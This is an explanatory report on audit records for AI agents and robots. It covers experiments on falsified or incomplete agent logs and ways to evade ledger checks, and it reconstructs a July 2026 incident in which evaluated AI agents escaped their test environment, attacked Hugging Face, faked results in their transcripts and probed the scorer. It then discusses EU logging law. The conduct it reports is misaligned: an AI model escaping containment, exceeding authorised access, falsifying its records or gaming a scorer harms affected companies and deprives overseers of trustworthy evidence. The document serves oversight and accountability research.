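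A care robot alone in a home has no other robots nearby to check its account of events. Thousands of care robots in other homes could keep copies of the log from Rose's robot, the one in the imagined investigation of her fall. They could confirm who signed each entry and in what order, and perhaps reject a physically impossible speed, but they could not see whether she had fallen. Strobel and colleagues likewise concede that a single robot could do the task in their study, but with no protection if that robot were faulty. In Rose's home, a second account would have to come from Rose herself or from another device in the room, such as a fall detector run by a different company.

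## What a sealed log leaves out: tests on AI agents' records

An AI agent's harness usually writes the only record of what the agent did, so an investigator has to rely on that one account. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far outsiders can check such a record. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct doesn't prove what it did.

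They ran five harnesses for coding agents on fourteen tasks. Three of the harnesses are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode), and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Eight tasks recreate failures from real incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. They used DeepSeek V4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for 140 runs each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses. Each run lasted at most seven minutes.

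Three language models and a panel of volunteers then read the records without having seen the runs. They also received two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the changes to the code. The researchers kept their own log outside the harness, so they could tell what each record had left out.

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

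Dai and colleagues first looked for better records in sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including the five harnesses. A language model searched their source code for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. It found no such record in any framework. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three kept a log that only grows, written by the framework itself. One of those three added a checksum.

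A model from another company also found no such record in any of them. No person re-checked this part of the audit. Two volunteers reviewed 33 of the model's other verdicts and agreed with 26, just under the researchers' 80% standard. The audit also excluded closed-source products, such as Claude Code, and operators can add outside logging, so the result describes what open-source frameworks provide by default.

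### False records with valid seals

The researchers next added a hash chain to aider and altered the program to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a statement the model had never made, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The chains worked as designed, because aider sealed whatever it had just written, even if that record was incomplete. The flight recorder described earlier has the same limit, and Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal" of their design.

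SWE-agent produced incomplete records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several, or included a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for another. It saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. As a result, 19 of its 28 records with GPT-5.5 lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total.

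The harness had refused at least 35 of the missing calls, so the records mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions. That makes the fault less serious, but an investigator may need to know that an agent tried to delete a database even if something stopped it. SWE-agent produced misleading records in four of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in twelve of 28 with DeepSeek, so a company that switches models could end up with a less complete log without changing its logging software. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

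### Readers who find the fault and miss the forgery

To test the readers, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records. Each copy had one item removed, changed or added. They improved the script that made these changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers then saw one version at a time:

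| Reader | Named the software fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Records help readers work out what went wrong. Given only the final code, no model identified the fault in more than 17% of runs. But a reader who understands a record well may still not notice that someone has altered it. Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it flagged records so readily, including unaltered ones. If one record in a hundred were altered, about one in twelve of Claude's alarms would be correct, compared with about one in fifty of Gemini's.

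Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 honest records and 8 of the 14 incomplete ones. These samples are small, but they give no sign that either model could tell honest records from incomplete ones.

The invented statement about passing tests was easier to detect, probably because the records contained no output from those tests. Claude flagged it in all 14 records when asked whether they were faithful. When asked only what had happened, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who wants a model to look for false entries should therefore explicitly ask it to check for them.

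The models also overstated their evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label each one as corroborated or not. A program then determined who had written each passage. It applied a lenient standard, counting any passage the agent hadn't written as corroborated, even a tool's output that the harness had filed. Claude called 87% of its quotations corroborated, and the program confirmed 69%. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. Only 16% to 22% of quotations came from material written outside the harness.

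### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities with a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own log. All traffic with the model passed through a proxy, a program that logged each message before forwarding it. A separate monitor logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. The researchers call the combined log a ledger.

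A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. A tool call in the ledger but missing from the record is an omission, like those in SWE-agent's logs. A sentence in the record that never appeared in the model's traffic is an invention or a rewrite, like aider's claim about the tests. This comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed hash-chain verification.

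Each record format needs its own rule for splitting the record into items, plus a few exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself. The researchers tried the method on altered and clean records, one at a time:

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
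| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs is too favourable, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The first GPT-5.5 test is stronger evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began. In the second GPT-5.5 test, the count of 52 includes five omissions that the scoring script found only after the researchers corrected how it read opencode's database.

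On 15 of the 84 clean records, the comparison also found tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The researchers rightly don't count these as false alarms. But even with zero false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. A fleet that produced a million records a day could then have as many as 35,000 false alarms a day, and ruling that out would take much larger tests.

The ledger adds little overhead. The proxy delayed each model call by about 1.2 milliseconds. The ledger needs to hold about as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.8 times as much space because it stored duplicates.

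### Attempts to defeat the ledger

The researchers also gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable false entry to each of 100 records. The checking program caught all 65 entries that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. It checked only whether the words had appeared anywhere in the ledger, so a true "all tests pass" from early in a run could reappear after a later failure.

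A stricter version lets each ledger entry account for only one record entry. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round of the test, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records. The original version had flagged none of them.

A harness can also give false results to the model it runs. In another experiment, a modified mini-swe-agent reported failed tests as passed to both the model and the record. The traffic log contained the same false result as the record, so comparing the two revealed nothing. The monitor had separately logged each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false reports in all 11 runs with a failure to hide, and raised no alarms in 14 normal runs.

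The ledger has no copy of the text of a run's last tool output, because a harness never sends that output back to the model. Someone could change the text undetected as long as it stayed consistent with the exit code. The comparison also doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes.

A larger gap is that the method assumes an honest operator. An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it to match a false record. The model provider may keep its own copy of each call, which allows a partial check. For the first GPT-5.5 test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls. None of these copies shows what the agent's commands did to files, so the operator still holds the only evidence of that. The tests also covered only short coding tasks, and agents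 that work for weeks or delegate to one another may leave other kinds of gaps.

### Why an unrecorded violation blocks a clean verdict

Zhao gives a proof that explains why the hash chains failed. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both sent with permission. The log fits two possible histories:

1. The agent sent those two emails and no others, so it followed the rule.
2. The agent also sent a third email without permission and left it out of the log.

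An auditor who has only the log sees the same evidence in both histories, so any fixed method of judging it must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a method that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

Signatures and anchors don't change this, because an email that never entered the log has no effect on the log's hashes. The argument applies to any number of entries. A sound audit can't return "supported" if a violation could have happened without changing any record outside the audited party's control. It can still return "contradicted", since one proven violation refutes the claim.

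The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. It also requires that a sound method never be wrong. Financial auditors accept some risk of error, but Zhao does not consider sampling or tolerable error. An auditor could still conclude that a hidden violation is unlikely, but would need evidence from somewhere other than the log. The 33 misleading records out of 365 give a rough idea of how often coding harnesses leave gaps by accident, but they don't measure deliberate concealment by an operator.

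### One company's emails in March

Zhao's teaching case shows how the verdicts work. A company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor first restates this as a testable claim that, before the agent sent each email with an attachment outside the company in March, a signed-in person approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

Three systems keep relevant records. The agent logs what it sends, an authorisation server logs permissions, and a mail gateway logs every delivery to an outside address. The auditor finds the following:

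| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment | This email met the policy |
| For a second, the chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | This email broke the policy |
| For a third, the agent's log names no permission, and the company has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
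| The gateway shows a fourth email, which is missing from the agent's log | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have used the same account |

The second email contradicts the claim about March, and would still contradict it if the lost log were found. The policy requires a permission tied to a particular recipient and file. The user who clicked "confirm" may well have meant to approve the email, but the only record of the click was written by the agent's own software.

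Without that second email, the claim would still be undecidable. To rate the claim "supported", the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a valid permission for every delivery in it from the agent. The company could make this possible by having the gateway record which program sent each email and keeping a backup of the server's log.

Whether the gateway counts as independent depends on who is being audited. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same company run the gateway and the authorisation server, which is adequate when the company audits the team behind the agent. If a regulator audits the company, however, the company controls all three records, so by Zhao's own argument the regulator could not return "supported" on those records alone.

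### Where a second record can come from

A gateway is probably the most practical second writer for software agents, because it works with existing services without their cooperation. It can also prevent violations. If the company's mail gateway had checked for a valid permission before delivering, it would have stopped the second email.

However, a gateway records only what passes through it. An agent that can browse the web might send the same file from a webmail account. Dai and colleagues blocked such routes by confining each GPT-5.5 run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. Such confinement would be harder for a company whose agents need access to hundreds of services.

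A complete gateway log may also lack the facts a rule depends on. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent sent something, but not whether the content was legally protected data or whether the channel led outside the organisation. A log can also show that an action ran, but not whether a person had the authority and time to stop it. The operator would have to label its data and channels, and record who could intervene, before the agent acts.

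The services that an agent uses can also keep records, much as both sides report an order in the US stock market. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each service signs a receipt for every call it gets from an agent. The receipt contains the time, the result and hashes of the data exchanged. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public transparency log. The owner can collect the receipts and compare them with the operator's account. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because they don't hold the service's signing key.

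Actions that involve no outside service, such as deleting files on the agent's own computer, leave no receipt. A service can also collude with the operator, and Figuera's design assumes at least one service is honest. Most importantly, services have to adopt the protocol, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to. When one company both owns and operates the agent, only that company can read the receipts, so a regulator would need the power to demand them.

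Attestation, in which hardware confirms the software version, could make the operator's own recorder more trustworthy. It would have exposed the modified aider, but it would not have helped with SWE-agent, which dropped tool calls even though it ran exactly as its developers released it. Attestation shows only that a known program is running, so someone also has to check that the program records everything.

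Attestation works best with a gateway. If only the attested program holds the passwords and network access that the agent needs, the agent can't act on outside services without going through that program. An operator could then run the gateway itself and still give outsiders some reason to trust the log, though they would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Why a robot is harder to route through a gateway

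A software agent needs a network connection and a valid account to send an email, so whoever controls these can make every email pass a checkpoint. A robot acts directly on its surroundings, so it can knock someone over without a connection or an account.

Engineers could place a gateway between the software that decides on a movement and the motors that carry it out. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) treats these as separate stages. A planner sends a command, and the actuator then has to receive, translate and execute it. A log of commands therefore shows what the planner requested, but the robot does something else if a wheel slips on a wet floor or a motor sticks.

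A robot may also move when it has received no command. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) describes tests on a robot that was secured with hardware attestation and received motion commands 50 times a second. When an attack cut its connection, the commands stopped and the robot veered off its elliptical path. A gateway's log would have had no entries for this part of the journey, which an investigator would most want to understand.

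Commands at that rate are 20 milliseconds apart, and a local gateway as fast as the *Hearsay* proxy would use only about 6% of that interval. Matching the two sides' records would be harder than keeping up with the commands. The test network lost between 0.02% and 0.08% of its data packets under normal conditions. If commands were lost at the same rate, the sender's log would contain 36 to 144 commands an hour that the robot never received. A checker would have to tolerate these gaps, and someone could hide a few deliberate omissions among them.

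A second record of a robot's physical actions has to come from something that can observe them. Exit codes gave a second record for coding agents, because they showed what a test had done regardless of what the harness reported. For robots, it might come from a building's cameras, or from the doors and lifts the robot uses. If a different company runs the lift, its log could confirm that a delivery robot rode to the fourth floor at 2:05 p.m., but not whether the robot hit someone in the corridor on the way.

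## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: reconstructing what hundreds of AI agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators then had to work out what hundreds of agents had done, partly from logs that some of the agents had tried to falsify.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those 700 ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

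### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents using a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents had taken control of the shared service |
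| 7 July | Testing resumes on a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and an outside team publish their reports |

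Accounts of the attack's length differ because they use different starting points. According to the writer Dubach, the first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and the company cut off access on 13 July, which gives the five days mentioned earlier. But by OpenAI's timeline, the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the break-in itself ran from 11 to 13 July.

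Hugging Face could not tell from its own records who was behind the attack. The company blamed "an autonomous AI agent" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also did not know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

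When the two companies spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was only asking, as a customer, whether its data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence, and if they had compared it on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

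The delay was longer in a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026 and was discovered in August. The government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. Better logs might have led to an earlier discovery, but someone still had to decide to notify the government.

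### Two sets of records

OpenAI invited three outside investigators: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

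OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The account of the May warnings and the 19 July break-in therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board, from which they recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Hugging Face separately recovered 17,613 actions, according to Dubach, who added up its daily totals. Those actions were steps in the attack, while the messages also cover the agents' other projects.

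At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for known signs of the intrusion. To see what was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. A larger check by OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, so someone reading only those would have missed most of it even if every entry was genuine.

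OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board during the test and found 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent, including 93 to the exact action that wrote the message. One miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, so the second set was close to complete. The check could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels.

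Comparing the message board with the agents' transcripts resembles the stock market's two-sided reporting, since each message on the board should have a matching action in some agent's transcript. The comparison worked because two different systems had stored the records. But OpenAI held both sets of records, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

Tracing messages also helped establish who had written them. Agents chose their own names on the board and could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 identities had signed 429 messages. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

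### What the records lacked

The investigators estimate that the transcripts contain just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Restarts of the agents' environments erased some of the rest, and some transcripts stop early. The rebuild on 6 July also cleared older messages from the shared service. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

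The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the typical error is probably larger where they are sparse.

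At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain results that agents had faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one, but they could not rule out subtler fakes.

The agents did this because they expected an audit. They had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. An agent that expects its log to be read may therefore try to falsify it instead of following the rule, so a log used for scoring needs more protection than one kept only for debugging.

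OpenAI saw attempts to manipulate these records, but reports that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors read different logs from those transcripts, and neither report explains this.

### AI models reading the evidence

The investigators had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they assigned most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents went through the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering or attempts to warn a person. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages by hand but often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

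Some of those conclusions were wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the faked results, and a later search designed to find them still missed some, including those faked by the agent that had started the message board. The readers in the *Hearsay* tests had similar trouble spotting altered records.

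The readers could also be too lenient. One summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the code was malicious. A second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the action.

The investigators examined the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. A model from another company would have been safer for at least some of the passes, although it could have made similar mistakes.

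### How sure the investigators were about motives

Agents often knew the attack was outside their task. This is the firmest conclusion, because many said so in their reasoning. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. Ethical concerns rarely stopped the agents. Only three to six of the agents studied appear to have considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

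The agents' goal in attacking Hugging Face is less certain. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

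The investigators did not have time to check those labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, their interpretation fits the other evidence. Agents that could already produce the expected answers had less reason to steal them and more reason to learn how the scorer would judge them. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one of the published accounts was later edited to soften its claim about answer keys.

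The conclusion that agents seldom tried to deceive people is even weaker. It depends on AI readers that had already missed some deception, and the investigators say stronger examples may exist. They also could not rerun the research model under other conditions, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

### What sealed logs could have prevented

Tamper-evident logs would have solved only a few of these problems:

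| Problem | Would sealing have helped? | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents might have edited old records | Yes, if an outsider held earlier hashes | Regular anchoring |
| Agents put false results into transcripts | No, the log would have sealed the false results | A record by a second writer |
| Restarts erased activity | It could have revealed gaps in entries already anchored | A copy stored elsewhere |
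| Actions had no times | No | Ordinary timestamps |
| The first transcripts covered 30% of activity | No | A full list of agents and their runs |
| Staff let the test continue in June | No | A rule for when to stop |
| The companies connected their evidence late | No | An earlier exchange of evidence |

Anchoring would have been most useful for the message board, where hourly anchors would have let the investigators check whether agents had altered messages. Agents had administrator access to the system that hosted the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out.

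Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. These failures allowed the attack to happen, and they had little to do with sealing. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance. Two weeks passed between the alert and the break-in at Hugging Face, long enough for a person to have stopped the test.

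### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. The monitoring had focused on internal coding by its models. OpenAI aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying behaviour.

The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. A new procedure will specify who must join the response and who can decide to stop a test or notify an affected company.

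I think the rule about pausing is the most important of these changes, because in June the staff saw the alert and let the test run. The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common, since each one could interrupt research. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But it made that estimate after learning what to look for, and the investigators' remit did not include assessing its remedies.

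The plan does not include tamper-evident logs or copies of logs held by an outside party, so investigators of a future incident would again depend on OpenAI for their evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

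## Europe's logging duty for high-risk AI systems

OpenAI decided which of its agents' logs to keep and who could read them. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to an AI system's risk, gives companies less choice. Those that build or use "high-risk" systems will have to keep automatic logs, and the authorities will be able to demand them.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system professionally. An agent's operator is usually its deployer, and a company that builds its own agents is both provider and deployer.

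A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product.

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by the new date for their category are exempt until their design changes significantly, and if one unit is sold by that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. This exemption could matter more for robots, which may be sold unchanged for years, than for AI agents that are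 updated frequently.

### What the law requires of a log

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains these duties:

| Article | Who is responsible | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
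| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the log must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to log for these purposes.

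Article 12 does not require tamper-evidence, so a provider can comply using an ordinary file that an administrator could edit unnoticed. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs, and this requirement doesn't cover a company that edits its own.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by the developer of a log-signing tool, is right that a company with an unsealed log would struggle to show that it had changed nothing. But the article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected, because an investigator can still compare an unsealed log with a mail gateway's records.

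### Who can demand the logs, and what a missing log costs

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who has to supply the logs if an authority asks. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request records through the national authority. Article 21 does not give this access to people harmed by the system.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own or its group's general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data. But a preservation order would come too late for a machine that deletes its own copy of the data within minutes, as the Tesla in Florida did.

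The maximum fine for breaching the logging duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. The European Union changed the limit to the lower of the two figures for small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would owe at most €3 million.

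Failing to keep a required log is thus a violation in itself, which reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to keep poor records. The maximum fine for a practice that the Act prohibits outright is 7% of turnover, or €140 million for the larger company. If its log were the only evidence of such a practice, the company would risk a smaller fine by losing the log than by handing it over.

### A hiring agent and a robot vacuum cleaner

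Suppose an employer uses an agent from a software company to read job applications and reject the weakest. Filtering applications is an Annex III use, so the software company has a provider's duties and the employer has a deployer's. The log might record each application's score, the outcome, the model version and any decision a person reversed. If rejections jump after an update, the log can help reveal a new risk. The software company can look for errors across its customers, and the employer can check its own agent's decisions.

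The software company or the organization using the agent must keep the log, depending on who controls it. If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the software company probably has that duty. If both hold copies, an auditor could compare them to detect later edits, but the Act doesn't require two copies.

If the agent rejects a candidate on 10 January 2028, the six-month minimum ends on 10 July. A bias visible only across many decisions may take longer to find. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a good reason to keep hiring logs longer. By comparison, the provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years.

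A robot vacuum cleaner that uses AI only to plan an efficient route would not have to keep a log under the Act. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A private owner has no deployer duties either. A failure in a robot lawnmower's system for detecting children could injure someone, so that system would be high-risk if the mower also needed an outside assessment.

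Even then, the mower's maker would get its logging duty from a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation. That regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and extends mandatory safety requirements to robots' software and AI functions (van der Zwaan, 2026). To avoid overlapping rules, the 2026 amendment took machinery, and therefore most robots, out of the AI Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

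Those rules must reflect Articles 12, 13 and 19, but the amendment's list omits Articles 21 and 26. A robot's maker may therefore have to keep logs while the warehouse that runs the robot does not. The Machinery Regulation already has a narrower requirement. If a machine's safety software continues to learn, the machine must be able to record its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

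The duty does not cover many of the agents most likely to cause a dispute. Writing software is not an Annex III use, so a coding agent that deletes a company's live database would normally need no log under the Act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have been exempt too, because nearly all of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act excludes most testing before release. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would include Arkin's armed drones.

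### Standards that are still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the EU recognises a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. In April 2026, Help Net Security identified two relevant drafts. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers logging by AI systems. Neither was finished, and in July the EU was still citing late standards as a reason for postponing the law.

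The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a more specific draft on managing AI agents' identities, known as AIMS. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, the draft's originators argued that existing identity standards needed to be combined rather than replaced. *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version of the draft, requires each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same, so that audit records can rely on it.

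An IETF working group has since taken up the draft. Zhao reports that the September version requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent asked to send an email, without recording the recipient or attachment. The policy in Zhao's March example depended on both, so even a tamper-evident log with only these fields could not show whether the agent had followed the policy.

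The draft creates no legal duty and leaves each company to define its own policies and criteria for compliance. A separate IETF draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would link records from agents and the services they use into a single audit trail.

### Erasing a person from a permanent log

A tamper-evident log is designed to last, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Suppose the rejected candidate asks the employer to erase her application from the hiring agent's log. If the employer removes her entry, the hash chain breaks, and an auditor can't easily distinguish a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

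Each law makes an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that a company must keep under another legal duty. The employer could probably refuse the request for the first six months. After that, it would need another reason, such as a pending lawsuit.

Cryptographic erasure offers a way to remove the content without breaking the chain:

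1. The recorder keeps the details of the candidate's application outside the log, as the flight recorder does, and encrypts them with a key that it uses for nothing else.
2. When she asks for erasure, the employer destroys every copy of the key.
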